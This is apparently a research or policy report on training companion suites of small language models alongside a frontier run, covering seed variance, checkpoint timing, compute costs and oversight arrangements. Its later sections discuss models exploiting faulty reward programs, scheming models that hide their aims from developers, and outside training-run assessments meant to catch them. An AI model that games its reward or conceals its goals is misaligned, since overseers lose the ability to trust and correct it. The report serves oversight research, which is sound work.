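Whether a difference is large depends on the test. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, the ten 7-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 sentence endings, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions. Three seeds per recipe would be enough to detect a one-point difference between two recipes on HellaSwag, but COPA would need more than 70 per recipe. The same runs varied much less, relative to their average score, when the researchers scored them by probability instead of counting right answers.

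Three seeds can be plenty for one result and too few for another, even within the same set of models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models benefit from training on an artificial language before real text. Across three seeds, the gain in average score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9.

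Planners can use a pilot to estimate how many seeds a suite needs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation, then choosing the smallest difference worth detecting. Comparing two independent groups of runs then takes roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² seeds per recipe, so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

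All of this assumes that scores cluster around an average, and some do not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that were trained on addition and then tested on longer sums than those in their training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one scoring well and the other badly, so almost no run scored near the average. With one seed per size, the same ability could seem to appear suddenly or to improve smoothly as models got larger, depending on the seed. If half of all runs belong to each group, three seeds will all land in the same group 25 per cent of the time, while ten seeds will do so only 0.2 per cent of the time. A suite should therefore report every run's score as well as the average.

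### More seeds or larger models

If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. One run at 6 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 16 runs at 1.5 billion or 225 at 400 million. Extra seeds at the smaller sizes add little compute, so it is hard to justify running the same number at every size. Five seeds each at 400 million, 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters would use as much compute as 5.3 runs at the largest size. Ten seeds at each of the two smaller sizes and three at the largest would use as much as 3.7.

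This saving depends on using small models to estimate how much large ones vary. If the spread were the same at all three sizes, researchers could pool their estimates, and the interval for the three largest runs would shrink from 2.5 standard deviations on either side to about 1.2. Many researchers already measure the spread only at the smallest size. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, calls this common practice and uses five seeds at 400 million parameters.

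Evidence is mixed on whether the spread between seeds stays the same as models grow. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.41 points for two datasets at 1.3 billion parameters, but 0.03 and 0.09 at 3.3 billion. Each figure comes from three seeds, so the size of the drop is uncertain. PolyPythias showed the opposite pattern, with both of its bad runs at the largest size. A suite can include fewer large runs, but it needs at least three at the top size to reveal a major change in the spread.

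The smallest useful model is the smallest one that shows the trait being studied. On several of the harder tests, every PolyPythias model did no better than guessing, and more seeds would not have helped. Test format and the amount of training can also matter. The ten 7-billion-parameter models scored 25.9 per cent on the standard version of MMLU, where guessing gives 25, but 37.5 per cent when they had to complete the answer's text instead of choosing a letter. A 13-billion-parameter model in the same study suddenly improved on the standard version after about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as much text as the smaller models were trained on.

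For other abilities, a modest size is enough. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words such as "lamb". The 410-million-parameter model did 92 per cent as well as the 12-billion one, but the 14-million one did poorly.

The number of sizes a suite needs depends on the curve researchers want to fit. A straight line fits any two points, so testing it takes at least three sizes. The usual scaling curve, A/C^α + E, has three adjustable values and can fit any three points that flatten out as compute (C) grows, so testing it takes at least four.

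### Initial weights and data order

To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, Chang and colleagues trained two more models that each shared either initial weights or data order, but not both, with an earlier run. After safety training, models that shared only initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only data order. Models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. Sharing just one factor therefore did not make two models more likely to fail on the same prompts.

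Ordinary test scores also remain noisy when one factor is held fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and finds that accuracy varies substantially even when the data order stays the same and only the initial weights change.

A suite meant to measure the total effect of chance should change both the initial weights and the data order in every run. Separating their effects would take a grid, such as three sets of initial weights each trained with three data orders, for a total of nine runs. That may be worthwhile for a study of memorisation, where it could matter when a model saw a passage. Either way, the developer should record separate seeds for the weights and the data so that others can vary them independently later.

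### When to save checkpoints

Much of the change in pretraining happens very early. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of PolyPythias models differed between five seeds. Little changed until step 16. The models then became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then the larger ones slowly converged again. The first three phases took only 1.4 per cent of training. The MultiBERTs have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so Fehlauer and colleagues could see only the later part of this pattern in them.

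Rivière and Trott found abrupt improvements at steps 1,000 and 2,000. For most models they used 20 checkpoints, 13 of them from the first 2,000 steps. If the 20 had been evenly spaced, the first one after the start would have come at about step 7,500, and they would have missed both jumps.

Pythia's schedule suits this pattern well because it is densest in the first 512 steps. In the middle of training, a suite can save fewer checkpoints than Pythia did, because anyone with the code, data and saved optimiser state can resume from one checkpoint to fill the gap before the next. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a resumed run would stay closer to the original later in training than at the beginning, which is another reason to save most densely at the start.

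Several checkpoints near the end of a single run can also help estimate how much a test's scores vary between seeds. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied a lot between seeds also tended to vary a lot among the last checkpoints of one run. The variation among late checkpoints predicted 82 per cent of the differences between tests in how much scores varied with initial weights, and 86 per cent for data order. The team recommends using at least nine checkpoints for this estimate.

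A developer has only one frontier run, but it can test that run's last checkpoints. Companion models trained with the same recipe would show how seed noise relates to checkpoint noise, which could let the developer estimate the frontier model's seed noise from its checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues tested only knowledge, mathematics and code, so whoever runs the suite would first have to check whether the relationship holds for safety tests.

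Saving several late checkpoints also helps researchers avoid mistaking one odd checkpoint for a problem with the whole run. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that word predictions developed almost identically across six seeds and three architectures. But in an older set of GPT-2 runs, a single odd checkpoint caused most of the late disagreement between seeds.

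### Whether to repeat post-training

Repeating the post-training helps somewhat in estimating a recipe's overall failure rate, even though Chang and colleagues found that two post-trained versions of one base model failed on nearly the same prompts. By their variance shares, post-training one base model six times would remove about 31 per cent of the chance variance in the estimated rate. Post-training six base models once each would remove 83 per cent. Three base models with two versions each would remove 73 per cent and need only half as many pretraining runs as six.

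But their safety training left out reinforcement learning, which many developers now use heavily and which can be much less stable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used reinforcement learning to push models towards bad behaviour and tried several ways to stop it from spreading to other situations. All but one of these methods failed with at least one seed, and the bad behaviour began at very different times in different runs.

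Other forms of post-training can be noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or method, and the researchers calculated that confirming their largest effect, of 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version. Yet the model reasoned in Greek every time under all three seeds tested. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a 151-million-parameter Turkish model, gives helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for three seeds of one recipe. That range is almost as wide as the range across all the recipes the project had recently tried.

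A companion suite should therefore repeat post-training at least twice for each base model, and more often for one or two of those models if the frontier recipe includes reinforcement learning.

### Three possible designs

Each design below is for a different question. The last column gives pretraining compute as a multiple of one 6-billion-parameter run, assuming that training text grows in proportion to model size.

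| Research question | Sizes | Pretraining seeds | Post-training | Checkpoints per run | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a safety score is chance? | 1.5B | 10 | Twice per base model | 10, all late | 0.6 |
| When does a trait appear, and does the timing vary? | 400M, 1.5B | 6 at each size | None | About 56, mostly early | 0.4 |
| Does a trait strengthen with size? | 100M, 400M, 1.5B, 6B | 10, 10, 5 and 3 | Twice per base model | 10, all late | 3.4 |

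The safety design trains all its models at one size. If failure rates vary as much as they did in the jailbreak study, ten runs would estimate the recipe's average failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for three runs. The late checkpoints would show whether variation between checkpoints can be used to estimate variation between seeds on safety tests.

The timing design needs at least six seeds, because the two-standard-deviation rule cannot flag an outlier with fewer. Each seed should use the same data order at both sizes, so that checkpoints from the same step have been trained on the same text. A run as long as Pythia's could save checkpoints at step 0, at each power of two up to 512, every 1,000 steps up to 20,000, every 5,000 steps after that, and at the final step.

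The scaling design has four sizes so that researchers can test a curve with three fitted constants as well as fit it. Its weak point is the largest size, 6 billion parameters, where three runs give a usable average only if their spread resembles that of the smaller models. Dropping one of those three runs would save nearly three times the compute of the 25 smaller runs combined. But two runs on their own give a confidence interval that extends nine standard deviations either side of their average, so the result at that size would depend almost entirely on the smaller models.

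## What a suite costs as a share of the frontier run

A suite of 18 models with up to 8 billion parameters could take 0.05 per cent or 16 per cent of the frontier run's compute, depending almost entirely on how much text each small model trains on. The best-known published estimate, about 0.1 per cent for a single small model, assumes that the model trains on far less text than a frontier model does.

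### The formula

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token.

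Dividing the suite's compute by the frontier run's cancels the six:

suite's share = (N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + … + NₖDₖ) / (N_F × D_F)

The sum on top has one term for each companion run, and N_F and D_F are the frontier model's active parameters and tokens.

If every companion model trains on all the frontier model's text, the tokens cancel too, and the share is the suite's total parameters divided by the frontier model's. If each companion model instead trains on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, r, the share is r × (N₁² + … + Nₖ²) / (N_F × D_F).

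The formula leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with passage length, and it is least accurate for very small models. In Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, for example, nearly three-quarters of the parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and looking up a token in the input table takes almost no computation.

### One suite with three token budgets

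Training a hypothetical frontier model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That token count is realistic, since *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports about 40 trillion tokens for one of Meta's Llama 4 models and 22 trillion for another.

The hypothetical suite has ten runs at 1 billion parameters, five at 3 billion and three at 8 billion, with more seeds at the smaller sizes because those runs need less compute. The 18 models have a total of 49 billion parameters. Training them all on the full 30 trillion tokens would take 49/300 of the frontier run's compute, or 16 per cent.

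The table compares that choice with two smaller budgets. The conversion from FLOP to processor time assumes that training runs at 30 per cent of the peak speed NVIDIA gives for its H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. The prices are based on the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour (one processor running for one hour) that Denain and Wu (2026) assumed for similar processors in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

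| Training text per run | Tokens for a 1B, 3B and 8B model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier run | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 20, 60 and 160 billion | 3.0 × 10²² | 0.05% | 28,000 | $42,000–83,000 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 100, 300 and 800 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.27% | 139,000 | $210,000–420,000 |
| All the frontier model's text | 30 trillion each | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 8.3 million | $12–25 million |
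| Frontier run, for comparison | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 51 million | $76–152 million |

The version of the suite that uses the most compute takes about 300 times as much as the one that uses the least, with the same model sizes and number of seeds. Cutting seeds saves much less. At 100 tokens per parameter, dropping one of the three 8-billion-parameter runs would save 26 per cent of the suite's compute, and dropping five of the ten smallest runs would save 2 per cent.

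A more specialised suite of ten 1.5-billion-parameter models, enough to measure how much a safety score varies by chance, would take 0.025 per cent of the frontier run's compute if the models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and 5 per cent if they were trained on the full text.

The shares also depend on the size of the flagship. If the next frontier run used ten times the compute, with parameters and tokens growing in equal proportion, the same 18 models would take 0.03 per cent of that compute at 100 tokens per parameter, and about 5 per cent if trained on all of the new model's text.

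### What each budget gives up

Only training on all 30 trillion tokens gives every companion model the same data as the frontier model. Researchers need this to study memorisation, or traits that might come from a few unusual documents. But it also gives the small models far more tokens per parameter than the frontier model, with 30,000 for a 1-billion-parameter model compared with 100.

Very long training can harm small models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell partway through training in every size of PolyPythias model except the largest, and fell most in the smallest. They link this to saturation, in which a model's internal representations are too narrow for the range of predictions it has to make. Their smallest model was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter. A 1-billion-parameter model is much wider and may not have the same problem, but a developer would need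 to check before committing 16 per cent of a frontier run's compute.

Training a small model on many tokens also takes a long time, because the model can use only so many processors at once. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model took about three days to train on 300 billion tokens with 64 Nvidia A100 processors. At that speed, 30 trillion tokens would take more than ten months. Newer processors and larger batches would shorten this, but the suite could still be finished long after the frontier model.

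Training the small models on 100 tokens per parameter gives them the same ratio of text to size as this hypothetical flagship. DataDecide used the same ratio, so researchers could compare the spread between seeds with that of a public suite. However, an 8-billion-parameter model would train on only 2.7 per cent of the frontier text, and a 1-billion-parameter model on a third of one per cent. A random sample would keep the proportions of web pages, books and code about right, but any particular document would have only a 1 in 37 chance of being in the 8-billion-parameter model's training data.

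Sampling also changes how often text repeats. If the frontier recipe includes a valuable document ten times, the 8-billion-parameter model's training data would include it 0.27 times on average. Most runs would not include it at all, and hardly any would include it more than once or twice, so the suite could not show how repetition affects the flagship.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the models are much less thoroughly trained than the flagship, so more of the tests would be too hard for them. Short runs also shorten the later training stages. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, after 6 trillion of general pretraining. The same proportion of a 20-billion-token run is about 330 million tokens, or about 160 steps at Pythia's batch size, which may be too few for midtraining to have its usual effect.

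Adding one long run to the suite of short ones would avoid some of these problems. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on all 30 trillion tokens would take a third of one per cent of the frontier run's compute, slightly more than the entire suite at 100 tokens per parameter, and would bring the total to 0.6 per cent. If the model's behaviour fell within the range of the ten shorter runs of the same size, researchers would have some evidence that training on less text had not changed the trait they were studying.

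### Compute and processor time

Developers budget in GPU-hours, and a model's share of the hours matches its share of the FLOP only if small and large models use the hardware equally well. Ai2's Olmo 3 models nearly did. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), pretraining on 6 trillion tokens took 234,475 H100-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,050,287 for the 32-billion one. The larger model has 4.6 times as many parameters and took 4.5 times as many GPU-hours. Both runs achieved about 30 per cent of the processors' peak speed, as calculated with the 6ND formula, so the table uses that figure.

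Meta's Llama 3.1 fits the formula less well. The model card in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 1.46 million H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, 7.0 million for the 70-billion one and 39.3 million for all three sizes, which leaves about 30.8 million for the 405-billion one. Each was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The smallest model took 4.7 per cent as many hours as the largest, while the formula predicts 2.0 per cent. Meta may have run the small model less efficiently, or counted work beyond pretraining. If a companion suite exceeded the formula's prediction by the same factor at every size, the full-text version would take nearly 40 per cent of the frontier run's GPU-hours instead of 16.

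Shorter runs have been closer to the estimate. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports 1,536 H100-hours for a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, 3,085 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, and 3,905 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens. At those speeds, the suite with 20 tokens per parameter would take about 31,000 hours, compared with the 28,000 estimated in the table.

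### Checking the published estimates

#### The analog model

Upadhyay and colleagues want the law to require frontier developers to release small analog models. They estimated the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at Amazon's on-demand prices from May 2025, which come to $12.29 per GPU-hour. The last column shows the cost at Denain and Wu's prices.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost in the proposal | Cost at $1.50–3.00 per hour |
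|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 | $8,600–17,100 |
| Distil from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 | $1,500–3,000 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 | $1,050–2,100 |
| Storage and downloads for three years | – | $1,813 | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 | $13,000–24,000 |

Upadhyay and colleagues put the total at about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. They took the frontier cost from a *Wired* article of April 2023, and their percentage implies a frontier training budget of about $93 million.

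The 5,700 hours are too few to train an analog model on "identical training data", as the proposal's definition requires. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, which neither Olmo 3 run reached, an H100 could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens in that time, or about half of one per cent of the hypothetical flagship's text. At the speed in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the total would be about 117 billion tokens.

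The estimate follows the procedure of JetMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, so the analog may use only some of its parameters for each token. Even if it used a quarter of them, the same hours would cover only about 680 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the text used in the frontier run.

The proposal's size limits also conflict with the 0.1 per cent estimate. Upadhyay and colleagues would let an analog have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters, and they accept that compute should grow in proportion to size when the data stays the same. An analog trained on the same data would therefore take 0.5 to 5 per cent of the frontier run's compute, which is five to fifty times their estimate. The range would shift somewhat if the two models used different fractions of their parameters for each token. They argue that sharing the frontier run's data preparation and software would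 reduce the cost, but this would save only staff time and data work, and the training would need just as many calculations.

Meta used 1.46 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, about 256 times the 5,700 in the proposal. Those hours would have cost $18 million at Amazon's price, or $2.2 million to $4.4 million at Denain and Wu's prices. An open 8-billion-parameter model for under $100,000 is quite possible, but it would be a short-budget model. If lawmakers required identical data based on that price, they would impose a much larger cost than they expected.

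#### Pythia with 25 seeds

Biderman and colleagues considered training Pythia with several seeds in 2023 but decided against it. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in compute, which they called "ruinously expensive". Training one model of each of the eight sizes took 136,070 A100-hours in total, so 25 sets would take 3.4 million. If the estimate covered all eight sizes on one dataset, it implies a plausible price of $2.94 per A100-hour.

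The same training would be much cheaper now. The formula gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 25 sets, or roughly a million H100-hours at 30 per cent of peak speed. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that would cost $1.6 million to $3.1 million.

The two largest models accounted for 78 per cent of the original A100-hours, with 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 33,500 for the 6.9-billion one. Training 25 seeds of the remaining sizes would have cost about $2.2 million even at 2023 prices.

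PolyPythias trained only models of 410 million parameters or fewer. Its 45 new runs total about 6.2 billion parameters, and each used as much text as a Pythia run, so by the formula they took about half the compute of a single Pythia run at 12 billion parameters. Pythia's measured training times support this estimate. At those speeds, nine runs each at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would take 36,720 A100-hours, or 51 per cent of the 12-billion-parameter run, and the two smallest sizes would add only a little more.

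### Costs beyond pretraining

#### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Post-training takes a small share of the compute for a model with a long pretraining run, but it can take the largest share for a companion model with a short one. Morrison and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model took about 12,500 GPU-hours of post-training, roughly 5 per cent of what its earlier stages had taken. An 8-billion-parameter companion model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 7,200 GPU-hours of pretraining, so similar post-training would more than double its total compute.

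Reinforcement learning accounts for most of those hours. The model first writes many long answers, and a second group of processors then uses the results to update the weights. In Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Writing them used 87 per cent of the energy of that version's own post-training, while the processors doing the updates sat idle about three-quarters of the time. The formula 6ND does not describe this work because it leaves out both the writing of answers and the idle time.

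The ordinary instruction-following versions took less compute. At 32 billion parameters, the post-training specific to the instruction version took 7,128 GPU-hours, compared with 96,561 for the reasoning version. A suite that included only instruction post-training would use far less compute, but researchers could learn little from it about traits that reinforcement learning produces in a flagship reasoning model.

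The 18-model suite would take roughly 1 per cent of the frontier run. This total covers pretraining at 100 tokens per parameter, one 1-billion-parameter run on the full text, and post-training. Post-training would take about 174,000 H100-hours, or 0.34 per cent of the frontier run. That estimate assumes that post-training time grows in proportion to model size, starting from Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and that the developer post-trains every base model twice to measure how much results vary by chance in that phase.

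The suite can reuse the frontier model's synthetic training examples, which take a lot of computing to generate. Ai2 used about 4.9 million processor-hours on a government supercomputer to generate such data for Olmo 3. The supercomputer's chips are not directly comparable with H100s.

#### Failed runs

Biderman and colleagues trained all of Pythia twice. In the first version, three of the sizes had a different batch size from the rest, the two largest models followed a different schedule for reducing the learning rate, and no checkpoints were saved from the very start of training. The team retrained all 16 models to make them easier to compare. The project used 544,280 A100-hours, twice what it took to train the final models.

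A companion suite is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake, since a small inconsistency between model sizes can look like an effect of scale. Training and checking the smallest models first would catch many such errors while fixing them still takes little compute.

The developer should repeat a run that fails because of a broken machine or a wrong setting. But a run with a loss spike that the recipe itself can produce, as two of the PolyPythias runs had, belongs in the suite, because replacing it would waste compute and make the recipe look more reliable than it is.

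#### Staff

Someone has to adapt the recipe to smaller models, watch the runs, check the results and write the documentation. Upadhyay and colleagues allow for this work by doubling their estimate to 0.2 per cent of the frontier cost. Doubling is too simple for a suite, because staff time depends more on the number of sizes and stages than on the amount of compute. One engineer working for a year would cost more than the $42,000 to $83,000 of processor time needed for the version with 20 tokens per parameter. A team of several people would add only modestly to the $12 million to $25 million of processor time for the full-text version.

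Company accounts do not give a better figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, could separate staff costs from other spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic.

#### Accelerators taken from other work

Even the full-text suite is cheap relative to the budgets of frontier developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The full-text suite would cost at most 0.05 per cent of the 2026 figure, and the version with 100 tokens per parameter would cost less than 0.001 per cent.

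But rental prices understate the cost to a company that is short of processors. It could use the same hours to serve customers or test its next flagship, and either may be worth much more to it than $3 an hour. On a cluster of 10,000 H100s, pretraining at 100 tokens per parameter would take the equivalent of 14 hours of the whole cluster's time, and the full-text version would take 34 days. A developer could fit the shorter runs around other jobs, but using a large cluster for a month would probably need senior management's approval.

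### Reusing the developer's test runs

Final training runs use only a small part of developers' research compute. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours in the development of Olmo 3, of which 6.85 million, or 82 per cent, went to experiments, failed runs and other work before the final versions. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) repeats the figure with the qualifier "in some cases", and argues that sharing this exploratory work preserves its value because other groups can avoid repeating it.

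Experiments took 68.5 per cent of the pretraining total and more than 90 per cent of the total at every later stage. In an earlier study of models with simpler training, the team found that development took only about half of the compute.

Commercial developers seem to have a similar split. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. The remainder includes synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as small test runs. The estimates have wide margins of error. Still, if final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of research compute, even a full-text suite at 16 per cent of the frontier run would take only about 2 to 4 per cent.

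Most of the test runs a developer has already done would make poor companion models, so it could not easily assemble a suite from them. Developers do these runs to compare recipes, so nearly every run differs from the final recipe in some way. They often stop a run as soon as they have the result they need, and they have little reason to repeat it with another seed or keep its early checkpoints. Test runs can still use far more compute than a suite would. Ai2's pretraining experiments alone used 2.79 million GPU-hours, about 20 times as many as the 18-model suite would need at 100 tokens per parameter.

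Many of a developer's experiments are very small. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined every run in the development of Moshi, a speech model, and found that 13 per cent of them took nearly 90 per cent of the compute. The number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how many are large enough to be useful.

The most promising candidates for reuse are the runs a developer uses to predict the flagship's performance. These usually cover several sizes, follow a written rule for scaling the settings, and use a recipe close to the final one. If a developer already had one finished run at each of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all with the final recipe and 100 tokens per parameter, those three runs would provide 30 per cent of the suite's pretraining compute and leave 15 runs to do.

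Using them can bias the results, however. A developer often chooses a recipe because its test run scored well, and part of that score may be luck. Counting that run as one of three seeds would then make the recipe look better than it is. The developer could avoid this by leaving the run out of the averages for the tests used to choose the recipe, while keeping it for other purposes.

Small commercial models could also supply seeds for a suite. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B as a product, on roughly as much text as the family's 405-billion-parameter flagship. If its data and recipe were close enough to the flagship's, it could have served as the first seed of a full-text companion suite. Training two more seeds would have added about 9.5 per cent to the flagship's GPU-hours at Meta's reported speed, or 4 per cent by the formula.

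Neither source removes the need for new runs, but a developer can reduce the number by planning ahead. Before the test runs begin, it can decide to record their seeds, save early checkpoints, and finish the runs that use the leading recipe. If it waited until the flagship was complete, it would have to repeat runs it had already done.

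## Who trains the models: the developer, outsiders working inside it, or an independent institute

A frontier developer can train a companion suite with its real recipe without sharing trade secrets, but it would be reporting on its own product. Outsiders working inside the company could plan the runs and check that staff followed the plan. An independent institute could train similar models without the developer's permission, but with a different recipe. The choice depends largely on which findings from small or different models also hold for the flagship, and most of the direct evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

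### The developer

The developer has the data, the training code, the machines and the rule it used to adjust the settings as its models grew. Outsiders would have to guess that rule. The developer's advantage is even greater in post-training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) lists the material an outside assessor would want from that phase: the datasets of example answers (some from earlier models), the reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks a model practises on), the reward models that score the model's attempts, and the records of those attempts.

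Staff also change the training process while it is under way. If a model learns to exploit a faulty scoring program, they may fix the program and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or add examples that discourage the habit. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that these reactions together amount to a further round of optimisation, even when each one is reasonable. In a companion suite, a run with a new seed may never develop the fault, so someone has to decide whether to apply the original fix anyway or respond to whatever each run does. Outsiders could not make that decision without the developer's records.

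In 2026 Greenblatt suggested several experiments that depend on a company's actual training process. In each, the company would change that process in a particular way and study the resulting model, presumably without deploying it.

- The company could remove the influence of earlier AI systems. It would filter out AI transcripts and all discussion of how AI models since 2020 behave, reduce the alignment training to a simple core method, and then train on all the usual material for building abilities.
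- It could train normally but leave the chain of thought alone. This is the working a model writes before its answer. The company would start it off with clean examples and never reward or penalise the working itself.
- It could use every available signal, including the safety tests, to make the best-behaved model possible. One critic objected that training on the tests leaves nothing to measure the result with. Greenblatt agreed that the model's alignment would be uncertain, but he still wanted to see how much it differed from an ordinary one.
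- It could set every plausible choice to whatever makes dangerous behaviour most likely, short of training that behaviour directly. For example, much of the reinforcement learning might reward elaborate cheating. Greenblatt expects the best version to need many new environments.

An institute could try rough versions of these experiments on public data, but it would learn little about the company's own data and environments. Greenblatt would ideally run them close to frontier scale, though he thinks fairly small versions of many of them could be interesting. A companion suite would make the small versions easier to interpret. If a company trained one modified model with 1.5 billion parameters, it could compare that model with ten ordinary companion models of the same size and see whether the difference was larger than chance usually produces.

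The drawback is that the developer chooses which runs to do and which results to publish. Suppose it trains ten models and reports only the three with the lowest failure rates. If the rates follow a bell curve, the reported average will be about 1.07 standard deviations too low. With the spread that Chang and colleagues found in their jailbreak study, that is 3.7 percentage points, slightly more than the typical difference between two recipes. This can happen without anyone falsifying a number, because an engineer might honestly believe that the seven worse runs were faulty.

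Apollo Research also doubts that developers have enough reason to look for the most worrying problems. A company will investigate cheating that makes its model less useful, because customers notice. But a model that hides its aims well may still be a good product. The teams working on alignment during development also already seem rushed. Even a thorough and honest developer would struggle to prove its case, because the evidence is often too sensitive to publish.

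A developer could answer part of this by publishing a plan that lists the sizes, seeds and tests before training begins, and then reporting every run. Outsiders would still have to take the developer's word that there were no other runs.

### Outsiders working inside the developer

#### What they could check

Apollo Research proposes that independent organisations carry out "training-run assessments", detailed examinations of a frontier model's post-training. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers do not want while hiding its intentions or abilities. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training and then lose them, or learn to hide them, before release. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards, but argues that even a plausible chance of this justifies developing these assessments.

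The proposal starts with tests of intermediate checkpoints. The developer could run an outside team's tests and return the results, or let the team query the models directly and follow up on anything odd. With deeper access, assessors would inspect the training data and environments to learn whether a model had been rewarded for the behaviour they saw in a test, and whether that behaviour came from one broken dataset or from pressures across hundreds of environments. A separate review would cover the decisions staff made during training and what prompted them.

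A companion suite would complement these assessments, which examine a single run, by repeating a run at smaller scale. If assessors find a worrying behavior at one checkpoint of the flagship model, companion models can help show whether the training recipe tends to produce it.

Trade secrets are the main obstacle. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training text, from information that somebody could pass on in a few sentences, such as an algorithm or an architecture. The developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. For the rest, it has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements. A companion suite involves both kinds, and anyone who designs the smaller models has to know the architecture and the scaling rule. Apollo Research suggests developing the methods on an older training run, whose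 secrets matter less. The first companion suite could likewise be built for the developer's previous flagship model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that independent auditors should verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, including training processes, staff interviews and compute allocation records. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out major deception by the company only at the highest level.

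Auditors of a companion suite would need to see the log of individual compute jobs, because a hidden run would be too small to notice in a monthly total. A 1-billion-parameter run at 100 tokens per parameter takes about 560 H100-hours, or roughly 0.001% of the hypothetical frontier run in the cost estimates above.

The outside team could also choose the seeds after the developer has fixed the recipe, which would stop the developer from training twenty models and submitting the best ten. The developer could still rerun a seed that gave a disappointing result, because runs with the same seed diverge, so the team would also need the job log. To check that a submitted model came from the stated recipe, the team could load one of its checkpoints, repeat a few hundred steps with the recorded data, and see whether the loss followed the original log.

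#### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, now known as "embedded evaluators". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, drew criticism. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods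 when moving between auditing and industry.

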